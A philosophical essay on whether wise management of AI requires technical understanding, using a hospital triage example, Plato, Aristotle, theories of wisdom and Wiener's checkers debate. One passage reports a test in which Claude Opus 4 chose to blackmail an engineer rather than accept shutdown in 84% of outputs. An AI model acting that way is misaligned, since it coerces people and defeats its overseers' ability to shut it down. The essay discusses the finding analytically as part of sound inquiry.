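# Does managing AI wisely require knowing how it works?

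## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise doctors, write software and answer the public's everyday questions, but the people who decide on their use often cannot explain how the systems produce their outputs. Many people accept the necessity claim, that no one manages AI wisely without knowing how it works, and conclude that technical understanding must come before deployment.

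Suppose a hospital director must decide whether the emergency department may use an AI system that reads a nurse's notes and recommends which arriving patients should see a doctor first. The system passed its tests, but nobody, including the company that built it, can explain why it puts one patient ahead of another. If the necessity claim is true, the director cannot manage this system wisely as things stand.

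Yet the same hospital prescribes metformin, a diabetes drug. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* points out that millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years, although nobody fully understands its mechanism. This suggests that a missing explanation is not, on its own, a reason for a hospital to refuse something. The comparison is limited, though, because metformin reached patients through animal studies and clinical trials, and the director may have nothing as thorough for the software.

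### The argument

The case for the necessity claim has three steps:

1. Managing a system wisely requires judging what it will do in the situations that one's decisions bring about.
2. For AI, that judgment requires knowing how the system works.
3. So wise management of AI requires knowing how it works.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The premise about judgment is hard to reject outright, because a director with no idea how the system will handle a small child, or notes in broken English, puts patients at risk. But the premise should be read as requiring only some foresight, since nobody foresees every output and a director can reduce how much foresight is needed. For instance, the director can let the system flag patients for an extra check without changing the order the nurses set.

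Most of the dispute is about whether judging an AI system's behavior requires knowing how it works. Opponents of the claim say that people predict many things from a track record alone. Defenders reply that a track record covers only situations that have already come up, and the director's decision will create new ones.

"Requires" here expresses a necessary condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of using the key, which is necessary for opening a locked front door without force. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. If all elephants have trunks, being an elephant is sufficient for having one.

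The necessity claim is that if a person manages AI wisely, then that person knows how it works. On the standard account of conditionals, this is false only if the person manages AI wisely without knowing how it works. One such manager would therefore refute the claim. An engineer who knows a system thoroughly and releases it recklessly is a counterexample only to the separate claim that knowledge is enough for wisdom.

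The bare formula is still too weak to capture what people mean. If nobody has ever managed AI wisely, "every wise manager had the knowledge" is true simply because there were no wise managers. It would also be true if careful people just happened to read up on technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so, using the example of a man named Lambert who attends only good seminars. His contributions may make the seminars good, or he may just be able to tell which ones will be. Technical knowledge could likewise be only a sign of a wise manager. The necessity claim has to mean that wise management depends on the knowledge, so that people without it fail because they lack it. Possible cases and cases from other fields are then relevant to the claim, as is the record of today's AI managers.

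Lucky successes do not refute the claim either. If a director buys the system on a whim and waiting times fall, the good result does not make the decision wise.

### Managing, knowing and wisdom

Managing a system covers the decisions to build, release, oversee and withdraw it. Different people usually make these decisions. A company builds and releases the triage system, the director brings it into the hospital and can remove it, and a regulator may oversee both. Some of these decisions are final. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, cannot be recalled once released. Whoever releases such a model therefore has more to foresee than the director does.

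"Know" is also ambiguous. It can mean knowing a fact, as when the director knows that the system passed its tests, or having an ability, as when a nurse knows how to write notes that the system handles well. "Knowing how it works" sounds like an ability, but someone can know how a system works without being able to operate it.

Knowing how AI works is closer to understanding, which means grasping how facts depend on one another well enough to tell what would happen if something changed. A hospital director who has memorized an engineer's explanation of an AI system may know that it is true, but one who understands it can also work out what will happen when the hospital redesigns the form nurses use for their notes.

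Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is good judgment about what to do, all things considered. It involves weighing aims and drawbacks as well as facts, and philosophers disagree about whether it requires specialist knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026).

### How developers make a language model

Suppose that the triage system runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one. They collect examples from across the internet and clean them. In pre-training, they feed these to a neural network, which consists of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The network predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights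 to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, the developers train the model further on chosen material and reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a check. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters for harmful text, release the product and keep updating it. The developers know what data they used, what they trained the network to predict and what they rewarded. But the training algorithm, rather than a person, set the billions or trillions of weights, and the model spreads information across its units in a way that often prevents researchers from tracing how a particular input leads to a particular output.

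Researchers can inspect a model's inner workings but do not fully understand them. Anyone with the model on a computer can see its units, the connections between them and which units become active as it answers, as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains. Researchers first looked for units that each stood for one concept, such as cats, but found no such arrangement. *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares a neural network to a plant that someone has grown rather than a bridge that someone has built, and notes that people knew that steam engines worked long before they knew how. Interpretability, the research that tries to find out what goes on inside a trained model, has improved understanding somewhat, and the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a dispute over how much further it can go.

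### Four kinds of knowledge

"How it works" can therefore refer to quite different things. Four kinds of knowledge matter for the necessity claim.

| Kind | What one knows | What the director might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design knowledge | How people built and trained the system | Whose records did the company train it on, and what did it reward? |
| Mechanism knowledge | Which internal processes of the finished system produce its outputs | What inside the model put this patient ahead of that one? |
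| Behavior knowledge | What the system does under which conditions, and where it fails | Does it do worse with children, or with very short notes? |
| Knowledge of effects | What the use of the system does to people and institutions | Do nurses stop checking? Who waits longer than before? |

Much of the public argument about whether anyone understands AI comes from mixing these up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, replies that we do know how language models work: they associate words based on patterns in their training data. The two disagree less than it seems, because Amodei means the mechanism, and Salvaggio grants that the inner workings of the connected neurons remain obscure. Salvaggio argues that companies chose the data, instructions and safety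 measures, and could disclose those choices.

One of Salvaggio's own examples shows the limits of that general picture. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, with a prompt that left it to either blackmail an engineer or accept shutdown, and 84% of the outputs described blackmail. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising because a model continues the scenario it is given. That may be right, but nobody could have derived the 84% figure from a description of the training. Anthropic gained this behavior knowledge by running the model.

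A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity also comes in more than one form. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the philosophical notion to Paul Humphreys' work on computer simulations, and adds that opacity can stem from restricted access or exist for only some users. The director's ignorance of the training data is of this kind. The company could describe the data in an email, but it could not explain the mechanism, because it does not know the mechanism either.

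The director has test results, but these fall short of behavior knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in use. In one medical study it cites, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found that models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. In another, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A pass mark shows how the system did under test conditions, which may not resemble those in the emergency department on a Saturday night.

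### How the claim grows weaker

The strength of the necessity claim depends on which of these kinds of knowledge would satisfy it. If only mechanism knowledge would, the claim is bold, and it implies that almost no one, including the makers of large language models, can at present manage those models wisely. If design knowledge is enough, some developers qualify. If behavior knowledge is enough, the disputed premise is only that judging what a system will do requires knowing what it does under which conditions. That premise is close to a tautology, and hardly anyone denies it.

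If managing AI wisely requires knowing its mechanisms, then it requires knowing either its mechanisms or its behavior. The reverse does not hold, so each alternative added to the requirement makes the claim weaker.

It is easy to slip from knowledge of a system's behavior to knowledge of its mechanism without noticing. Someone may defend the claim by saying, correctly, that a director has to know where the system fails, which is a fact about its behavior, and then conclude that nobody should deploy it until researchers understand its internal mechanism. To defend the bold version, they would have to show that without knowing the mechanism, people can't learn how the system behaves, or can't rely on what they've learned in new situations. That is a serious thesis, and the evaluation gap lends it some support.

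The claim also depends on how much knowledge is enough. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on whether models represent the world in ways that do not fit human concepts, ends by asking how people should act if reliable control and verification become possible before full understanding does. Someone who demanded full understanding would have to say that, without it, nobody could wisely manage even a reliably controlled system, and few defenders of the necessity claim would want to go that far.

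### Three readings

The claim also leaves open who must have the knowledge, and what follows if nobody has it.

On the personal reading, each person who manages AI must know how it works. Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) comes close to this view when it complains that legislators charged with overseeing digital technology have barely understood it. The article reports that ChatGPT, when asked how many of Britain's 650 members of parliament might have the expertise to question AI companies, gave one name. That is weak evidence, and the article's examples of blunders don't support its conclusion. One American senator did not know that Facebook makes its money from advertising, and a congressman asked the head of Google about an iPhone, which Apple makes. Both could have avoided these mistakes without knowing how an algorithm works.

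On the collective reading, the knowledge need only be held by someone the managers rely on, so the hospital director may rely on the hospital's engineers. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used collective terms in New Delhi in February 2026 when he said that AI was "outpacing our collective ability to fully understand it, let alone govern it" (UN News, 2026). He wanted policy to rest on trustworthy facts that countries share, which places a demand on institutions but does not require individual ministers to know the details.

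But a director can't always rely on experts. Prospect notes that before the 2008 financial crash, almost all the expertise on derivatives was inside the firms that were spiraling out of control. The collective reading also gives the director little relief when the knowledge required is mechanism knowledge of a large language model, because hardly anyone has it.

On the deployment reading, the only wise choice when that knowledge is missing is not to deploy the AI. Khalili (2023) makes a similar argument in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*. Khalili argues that opaque AI suits users who do not care to understand the decisions that affect their lives, and that such users fail to realize their moral capacity. Khalili concludes that opaque AI is unsuitable for anyone who takes that capacity seriously, and that a society that wants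 practically wise members should avoid using it for morally important decisions.

Khalili does not ask for knowledge of mechanism, so this is not necessarily a verdict against the triage system. People drive cars without knowing how they work, and Khalili holds that wise decisions about AI require a qualitative account of what its use does to people's lives, not an understanding of its computational structure. That is mainly knowledge of effects, and a director who had it could pass Khalili's test with a system that no engineer can explain. It is less clear that the patient could, because Khalili also says that job applicants must be able to learn the criteria by which a system judged them, and an account of consequences does not obviously include those criteria.

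The deployment reading also needs a premise missing from the three-step argument, that refusing to deploy a system is a safe default which people can choose wisely without knowing how the system works. Refusal is itself a management decision, so if every wise decision about a system required knowing how it works, a director without that knowledge could not wisely refuse it either. Refusal is sometimes plainly the safe default, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early risks ineffective or harmful measures and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm. The hospital director faces a similar problem. If the director turns the system down, tired nurses will go on deciding the order in which patients are seen, and someone still has to judge whether that is better than using the system.

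## Socrates, the craftsmen and what wisdom requires

The necessity claim is partly about wisdom, and long before computers existed, people argued about how much a wise person has to know. In 399 BC an Athenian court tried Socrates for corrupting the young and not believing in the city's gods. Plato's version of his defense speech includes a story about skilled workers that bears directly on the claim.

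### The oracle and the craftsmen

The story comes early in Plato's *Apology*, which Harold North Fowler translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1* (1914). Socrates' friend Chaerephon asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess replied that nobody was. This puzzled Socrates, who did not think he was wise at all but also thought that a god could not lie. So he went looking for someone wiser than himself to present to the oracle as a counterexample.

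Socrates started with a politician who had a reputation for wisdom, and found that the man knew nothing worthwhile but thought he did. Later he asked the poets what their best poems meant. Almost any bystander could have explained the poems better than they could, and Socrates concluded that poets write from inspiration, like prophets, and not from wisdom.

Socrates questioned the craftsmen last, and they did better. He expected them to know many fine things that he did not, and they did. But because each of them was good at his craft, he also thought himself very wise about the most important matters, and Socrates judged that this folly overshadowed what they knew. He decided that he was better off with neither their knowledge nor their folly than with both.

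Socrates only hints at what the most important matters are, just before telling the story. He had once asked Callias, a rich man with two sons, whom he would hire to look after them. If the boys were colts, a horse trainer could bring out the qualities that make a good horse. Socrates wanted to know who has that kind of expertise about human beings and citizens, and the craftsmen presumably thought they had it.

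The craftsmen's knowledge was real, and Socrates says that in this respect they were wiser than he was. Their mistake was to let success in their craft make them confident about other subjects. An engineer who fully understands an AI triage system might make the same mistake by assuming that this knowledge settles whether a hospital should use it. So technical knowledge is not enough for wisdom, and it can make people less wise.

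That does not refute the necessity claim, because only an example of someone managing wisely without the knowledge could do so. Socrates was wiser than the craftsmen without knowing any of their crafts, but he was not managing a workshop, and he tells the court that his inquiries left him no time for the city's affairs or his own. At most, he shows that someone can be wise as a person without knowing any craft. A defender of the claim can accept that and still doubt that Socrates could have run a shipyard. The evidence is also thin, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, an older entry by the philosopher Sharon Ryan, points out that Plato does not show these conversations as he does in other dialogues, so readers cannot check how bad the craftsmen's reasons were.

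Socrates denied that the poets were wise, because they produced good work that they could not explain. Someone who believes that managing AI wisely requires knowing how it works could argue that a hospital director is in the same position if the department runs well with a system that nobody can explain. But Socrates asked the poets what their own work meant. The equivalent question for the director is why the hospital uses the system and on what terms, and the director may be able to answer it well without being able to explain the model.

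### Why humility is not enough

People often take the moral of the story to be that wisdom is knowing how little you know. Later in the speech, Plato's Socrates says that the most reprehensible kind of ignorance is thinking you know what you don't. His example is the fear of death, which people treat as if they knew it was the greatest of evils, when it may be a blessing. If wisdom were only humility, the necessity claim would fail, because the director could become wise by admitting ignorance.

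In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sharon Ryan rejects this theory. Many people who believe they are not wise are right. A wise person could also recognize their own wisdom, as Socrates in a way did, because he believed the oracle. In *Wisdom*, Whitcomb (2011) considers the more careful idea that wise people know exactly what they know and what they do not. He imagines someone who knows the distance between every two grains of sand on earth and exactly where this knowledge ends. This person would be perfectly accurate about the limits of their knowledge but might still be unwise.

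Swartwood and Tiberius, in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, use an imaginary man called Jones to explain why humility has some value. Jones knows that he is ignorant of the most important things but has no interest in learning about them. They think awareness of ignorance is worth having because it motivates people to look for what they lack, which it fails to do for Jones.

A director who says "I have no idea how this works" and signs the contract shows complete humility, but it would be wiser to find out which patients the company left out of its tests and to begin with a small trial. Those steps are ways of acquiring knowledge, so calling for humility still leaves open which knowledge a wise manager needs.

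### Aristotle's kinds of knowledge

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates kinds of knowledge that are mixed together in the story of the craftsmen. Scientific knowledge is the ability to prove, from first principles, things that could not be otherwise. Theoretical wisdom, or *sophia*, adds a direct grasp of those principles and concerns the highest things in nature. Craft, or *techne*, is a reasoned ability to make things. Practical wisdom is a reasoned ability to act well regarding what is good or bad for human beings.

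Craft and practical wisdom are easy to confuse because both deal with things that people can change. Aristotle says that making has a goal outside itself, such as a house, while acting well is its own goal. He also notes that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at the craft than one who cannot help it, whereas in practical wisdom the deliberate mistake is worse. An engineer who makes the triage system give bad advice in a rehearsal, to see whether nurses notice, shows skill, but a director who knowingly makes a bad decision does not show wisdom.

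Aristotle gives Thales and Anaxagoras, two early Greek philosophers who studied nature, as examples of learned people without practical wisdom. He says they knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was good for themselves, because they did not seek human goods. He contrasts them with men like the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for themselves and for people in general. He says people think of good managers of households and states in the same way.

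The examples of Thales and Anaxagoras, like that of the craftsmen, show only that knowledge is not enough for wisdom. Aristotle goes further in his remarks about food. One person may know that light meats are easy to digest without knowing which meats are light, while another knows only that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle thinks the second person is more likely to make people healthy. He thinks it is best to have both kinds of knowledge, but if he had to choose, he would take the particular fact over the general theory.

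In the hospital, the counterpart of the person who knows that chicken is healthy might be a nurse who has noticed that the system underrates patients with very short notes. That is behavior knowledge, and it could prevent a death even if nobody can say why the system does it. Unlike chicken, however, the system keeps changing as the company updates it. Aristotle also thinks that familiarity with particulars takes long experience, which is why he says that a young person can be a good mathematician but not practically wise. Nobody has long experience with a model released last spring. A defender of the necessity claim can fairly say that people have little of the experience with AI that Aristotle offers as an alternative to theory.

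Aristotle also considers the objection that people could do without practical wisdom by obeying those who have it, just as they get healthy without studying medicine. He answers that doing what the law orders does not by itself make a person just, but he does not dispute the point about medicine. This seems to let the director rely on others for technical knowledge, as a patient relies on a doctor, but not for the judgment about what to do with it.

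Swartwood and Tiberius reach a similar view about modern science. A polymath could understand the laws of physics, and even predict how people behave, and still have little idea of what matters in life. Living well doesn't usually require understanding relativity or the chemistry of plastics either. But it does require knowing some facts, as their argument against drunk driving shows. The argument combines the fact that drunk driving raises the risk of injury and death with the premise that you ought not to raise those risks. The fact alone isn't enough because, as David Hume pointed out, no set of facts implies what anyone ought to do.

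The director therefore could not learn what the hospital ought to do with a model from research into its inner workings. The argument's factual premise is also about what drunk driving does to people, and drivers can act on it without knowing how alcohol affects nerve cells.

### Knowledge, justified belief or understanding

Most philosophers who write about wisdom today agree that the wise have a good grasp of how to live. They disagree about what kind of grasp it is. Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, argues that it is knowledge, and names three things that the wise know:

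- what is good or important for well-being
- where they themselves stand in relation to it
- a strategy for obtaining it

Grimm thinks that each of these is necessary, and he leaves open what well-being consists in. To show why people need to know where they stand, he describes a man called Smith, who rightly believes that a loving marriage is important but wrongly believes that he has one. Smith's selfishness has been damaging his marriage for years, and he does nothing about it because he doesn't know. Grimm thinks that the craftsmen failed in the same way. They valued knowledge of what is just and good, but wrongly assumed that they had it. Socrates knew that he lacked this knowledge, and his strategy for getting it was to question everyone he could find.

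A director who cares about children's safety but wrongly believes that the triage system handles children well resembles Smith. To avoid Smith's mistake, the director has to know what is happening to the children. Knowing how the system works might help, but so might reviewing what happened to the last few hundred children who came in.

Sharon Ryan objects to making knowledge a condition of wisdom, because nobody can know something false and the sages of the past had many false beliefs. The astronomer Ptolemy, for example, had good reasons to think that the sun went round the earth. If wisdom required knowledge of such subjects, she argues, nearly everyone usually considered wise would fail to qualify because they lived too early. She also thinks that someone trapped in the Matrix, a computer simulation that the people inside take for the real world, could be wise if they had excellent reasons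 for their mostly false beliefs. On the theory she defends in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wise people have justified beliefs about many academic subjects and about how to live rationally. They are committed to living that way, have very few unjustified beliefs and are sensitive to their limitations.

Grimm replies that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets but probably not about how he stood with regard to virtue, love and friendship, so his errors in astronomy do not count against his wisdom. Confucius in the Matrix, however, would be badly wrong about where he stood. He would still know that friendship is good, but he would think he had friends when he had only computer code. Grimm admits that people feel pulled both ways about such cases. He counts it in favor of his theory that it explains why, since Confucius would still have part of what wisdom requires.

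Fileva and Tresan (2012) reply differently in *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*. They accept that a justified mistake about physics or geography need not make anyone unwise, but they think a justified mistake about morality can. Suppose a clever argument with a well-hidden flaw persuades a man that he should give up his own children so that surgeons can use their organs to save more people. Even if he could not have spotted the flaw, it would be strange to call him wise for doing it. They accept that wisdom then depends partly on luck, as it already does because intelligence depends partly on luck.

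This dispute affects the wording of the necessity claim. Suppose engineers tell the director, on good evidence, that the system gives most weight to chest pain, but they are mistaken. The director then has a justified belief about the mechanism but does not know how the system works. If Sharon Ryan is right, the director could still be wise, and the claim is false as it stands. A defender could require only a justified belief. But the claim required knowledge because managers have to foresee what a system will do, and a false picture of the mechanism does not help with that, however good the evidence for it.

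Shane Ryan (2021), in *Wisdom, Not Veritism*, holds that the wise have understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2026 entry on wisdom, which he wrote with Sharon Ryan, gives two reasons for this view. Understanding is more flexible than knowledge of a list of truths. And people can know things because someone told them, but being told how to live would not make anyone wise or a good adviser. A person can also understand something despite a few false beliefs, so the false beliefs of the ancient sages are less of a problem for this view.

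Of these theories, Shane Ryan's best supports the view that managing AI wisely requires knowing how it works. In his theory, wisdom requires understanding, and a director who has only the company's word that the system is safe does not understand it. But the wise person in his theory understands how to live well, which is different from understanding a machine. Even if the director does need to understand the system, it might be enough to understand how its errors increase as the notes get shorter. A hospital could learn this by varying the notes and comparing the results.

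### Does specialist knowledge make people wiser?

Whitcomb gives specialist knowledge a larger place. He compares two people, A and B, who know equally well how to live. A also has all of the best non-practical knowledge, whether in physics, metaphysics or something else, and B has almost none. Whitcomb thinks A is wiser but doesn't think B is more foolish, which is odd if foolishness is the absence of wisdom. He concludes that there are two kinds of wisdom. Practical wisdom is knowing how to live well, and theoretical wisdom is deep understanding of a subject, such as knowing the basic structures and laws of chemistry well enough to explain particular reactions.

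On this view, someone who figured out how the triage system works would gain theoretical wisdom about it. But a director who never learned this would be in B's position, and Whitcomb does not think B is foolish. He does say that wise people need the right background information to give good advice, and for the director this would include facts about the system.

Shane Ryan does not even agree that A is wiser. If two people are equally good at living and one knows more chemistry, Ryan sees no reason to call the chemist wiser. He also finds it plausible that people were wise before the scientific revolution. A defender of the necessity claim might answer that those people had no powerful machines to manage and that, as the philosopher Hans Jonas argued, modern technology has changed what ethics requires us to know.

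Grimm's theory suggests a compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that academic knowledge can contribute to wisdom as a means, when people need it to know how to live well. But the 2026 entry also raises a difficulty for theories like his. If the wise know strategies for obtaining what matters, then medical expertise should make people wiser, because health matters a great deal. Suppose two people know equally well how to live, but only one can open an emergency airway by piercing the neck of someone who cannot breathe. It seems odd to call that person wiser, and just as odd if the only difference is that one of them knows someone who can do it.

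Perhaps nobody can say how specific the knowledge that wisdom requires must be. Or wisdom may cover only general matters, as Aristotle suggests when he says that the practically wise deliberate about the good life as a whole and not just about health. Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan point out a drawback of this view, which is that people go to the wise for help with particular problems, and a wise person who knew only generalities could help them less.

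It may be better to ask what the knowledge allows a person to do. Suppose a guest at a dinner is choking and everything else has failed. A surgeon at the table who opens an airway acts wisely. An accountant who has never learned the procedure and tries it with a kitchen knife acts recklessly, and would do better to stay on the phone with the ambulance service. The accountant may be just as wise as the surgeon, but only the surgeon can wisely attempt the procedure.

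A lack of knowledge limits the director in the same way. A director who does not know how the system performs with children cannot wisely let it decide which children wait, but using it only to flag patients for an extra check may still be wise. So ignorance rules out some decisions, which is a weaker conclusion than the necessity claim. The deployment reading would follow only if ignorance ruled out every decision except refusal.

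### What the theories imply for the hospital director

| Theory | What the director would need | What follows for the necessity claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aristotle | Good aims, sound deliberation and particular facts about how the system performs | Experience can make up for missing theory, if there is enough of it |
| Grimm | Knowledge of what matters for patients, how they are doing and how to help them | The claim holds only if nobody can find these things out without knowing how the system works |
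| Sharon Ryan | Well-supported beliefs, including beliefs about the system | The claim is false as worded, because well-supported beliefs can be wrong |
| Shane Ryan | A grasp of how to live well that goes beyond what others have said | The company's word is not enough, but the director need not understand the mechanism |
| Whitcomb | Knowledge of how to live well, plus background facts | Knowing the mechanism adds theoretical wisdom, and lacking it does not make the director foolish |

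None of the five theories requires a practically wise person to know how a system works, though that knowledge could still turn out to be the only way to get the facts in the middle column.

Psychologists who study wisdom also put more weight on how people use knowledge than on how much they have. Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, describes wisdom as applying knowledge judiciously, which includes recognizing the limits of what one knows and balancing competing interests. This agrees with most of the philosophers but adds little independent support, because the field, according to Grossmann, relies too much on questionnaires that ignore people's situations.

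Fileva and Tresan also emphasize balancing interests. They see wisdom as a capacity to judge rather than a set of beliefs, and give the example of a colonel ordered to send his troops up a hill. He thinks that obeying would be immoral, and he knows that disobeying could ruin his family. He needs the ability to weigh the two and then act. The director might face a similar conflict if the system shortened the average wait but lengthened it for confused elderly patients. Knowing how the system works might help engineers reduce the conflict. If some of it remained, the director would still have to decide whose wait matters more.

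### Wisdom in a field

A defender can object that all this is about being wise as a person, while the necessity claim is about managing AI wisely. On this view, a hospital doesn't need someone who is wise in general to run its software. Grimm allows that someone can be a wise gardener, stock analyst or mechanic without being wise in general. He treats wisdom in a field as an extension of the central idea of wisdom, one that applies to fields that resemble living well.

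This is the defender's best reply, and part of it is plainly right. People who take on a field have to acquire its knowledge. Nobody can be a wise mechanic while knowing nothing about engines. If the accountant at the dinner had been the emergency department's senior doctor, people would ask how anyone could take that job without learning to open an airway.

For Grimm, being wise in a field mainly means being able to tell what is important in it, and which things are more important than others. A wise gardener knows what matters for healthy plants. That takes a lot of knowledge about soil, light and frost, but gardeners had it for thousands of years before anyone could explain photosynthesis. Since developers grow neural networks more than they build them, the gardener may be a better model for a manager of AI than the mechanic.

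Grimm adds that a field calls for wisdom only when people are uncertain what matters in it or how to achieve what matters. He thinks this is why it sounds wrong to call someone "wise with respect to mathematics", where people can often settle questions with certainty and need intelligence instead. So managers need wisdom about AI now partly because researchers are uncertain how it works, and it would be strange to hold that nobody can be wise about AI until they have removed that uncertainty.

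The defender can appeal to a more demanding account by the philosopher Jason Baehr, which Grimm quotes in order to criticize it. For Baehr, being wise in a field means knowing what is fundamental in it, understanding how the rest relates to that, and being able to apply this to new cases. This account requires knowing how AI works only if that is fundamental in the field. How the networks compute is fundamental for a researcher who studies language models, but someone who runs an emergency department mainly needs to know which patients cannot wait, what tired staff do with a computer's advice, and how often that advice is wrong. The hospital is a user of AI, and Plato and Aristotle both thought that the user of a thing can judge it better than its maker.

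Which of these the director has to know depends on whether managers make worse decisions when they don't know how AI works, not on the field being called "managing AI". Sometimes they probably do. A gardener who knows no biology can do well for years by repeating what has worked. But when an unfamiliar disease arrives, past seasons are no guide, and a plant scientist who knows how the disease spreads can say which plants to burn.

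The gardener does not have to be that scientist, and knowing when to call one is part of gardening wisely. Grossmann reports that some psychologists now ask whether wisdom belongs to people together with their surroundings rather than to individuals, which would fit the collective reading. But a director whose triage system starts to fail in an unfamiliar way may have nobody to call, because the company cannot explain the system either. The defender's reply is therefore only as strong as the evidence that AI systems fail in ways people could not have foreseen from past experience.

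## Wiener, the checkers program and the case for understanding first

In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about whether a machine could do things its maker had not foreseen. Their example was a checkers program that Samuel, who worked at IBM, had written and that had learned to beat him. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) took the program as a reason for people to make their understanding of machines keep pace with what the machines can do. Samuel thought his program gave no cause for alarm.

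### How the program worked

Checkers has simple rules, but nobody can play it by working through every possible game. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, calculated that this would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion moves a second. His program looked ahead instead, usually at least three moves, and further if a capture was coming. It then scored the positions it could reach and worked backward to choose a move, all in about 30 seconds.

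The program had to work backward because the opponent picks every other move. Suppose a bold move could lead to a position worth +50 or −20, depending on the reply, while a cautious move could lead to one worth +7 or +3. The program assumed that the opponent would choose the reply worst for the program, so it valued the bold move at −20 and the cautious one at +3, and played the cautious one.

Each score was a weighted sum. The program measured features of a position, such as its lead in pieces, multiplied each measurement by a weight that set its importance, and added up the results. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can go on using it. Samuel's program changed its weights as it gained experience. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, imagines the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces shifting from 9, 4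 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. With made-up measurements for two positions, the effect looks like this:

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score with 9, 4, 4 | Score with 10, 3, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| Position B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 25 |

The program would have chosen B before the change and A after it. Someone who had studied its earlier games would have expected the wrong move.

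To find better weights, Samuel had the program play against a copy of itself. One copy kept its weights fixed during a game while the other adjusted its weights after each move. If looking ahead showed that a position was better than its score indicated, the adjusting copy gave more weight to the features that had raised the score. When the adjusting copy won, the other copy started using the winner's weights.

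The program also stored positions it had encountered and their scores. If a three-move search ended in a position that the program had already scored by looking three moves ahead, it got the benefit of a six-move search. But storing positions was not enough to make it finish games. With two kings against one, almost every move still leads to a win eventually, so the scores did not favor the moves that won quickly. Several early attempts at learning failed because of problems like this. Samuel solved this one by reducing a score slightly for each move it lay in the future.

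Samuel let the program set the weights, but he fixed the goal himself by telling it that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had counted a piece advantage as bad instead of good, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at that.

After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program played better than Samuel did. The achievement was modest, because Samuel was no expert, and Wiener reports that Samuel could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. Samuel reported in a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that a much stronger version still could not outplay checkers masters.

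Samuel had design knowledge of the program because he wrote it. He could also have printed out its weights and worked through any move by hand, so he was far closer to knowing its mechanism than the developers of a large language model are to knowing theirs. He still lost to it, and Wiener points out that he would have won easily if he had foreseen all of the program's new habits. A person can know how a system works and still fail to foresee what it will do, because working out the consequences takes more time than they have.

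### Wiener's argument

Wiener's article grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. He was attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His argument against this has four steps:

1. When a machine learns, its designer and operator lose an effective understanding of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions.
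2. To control a machine, people need the information that tells them when to intervene, as well as the power to do so.
3. Machines work faster than people, so people may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished.
4. To prevent disasters, people's understanding of machines should therefore develop *pari passu*, or in step, with the machines' performance.

The checkers program supports the point about learning. Wiener accepts that people may in principle be able to comprehend any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worries that it will be later rather than sooner. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, would make the related point that people often learn of a technology's harm when it has become hard to change course.

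Wiener illustrates the point about control with locomotor ataxia. Patients may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but they can't stand up because they can't sense what position their bodies are in. Someone who can turn a machine off but can't tell when to do it is in the same situation. He also imagines a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until the owner goes bankrupt, having learned too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

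These comparisons support a weaker conclusion than the necessity claim. Healthy people can stand up without knowing anything about nerves because they can feel where their legs are. The factory owner needs a count of unsold bottles but doesn't need to know how the machines shape glass. In both cases, the information needed is about what is happening, which is closer to behavior knowledge than to mechanism knowledge. A hospital can get some of this information by checking every day which patients its triage system has left waiting, even if nobody can explain the system.

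But feedback can arrive too late to prevent damage. Wiener is especially concerned with machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot interfere once they have started them. Whoever starts such a machine has to predict what it will do, and can base the prediction on its past behavior or on an understanding of how it works.

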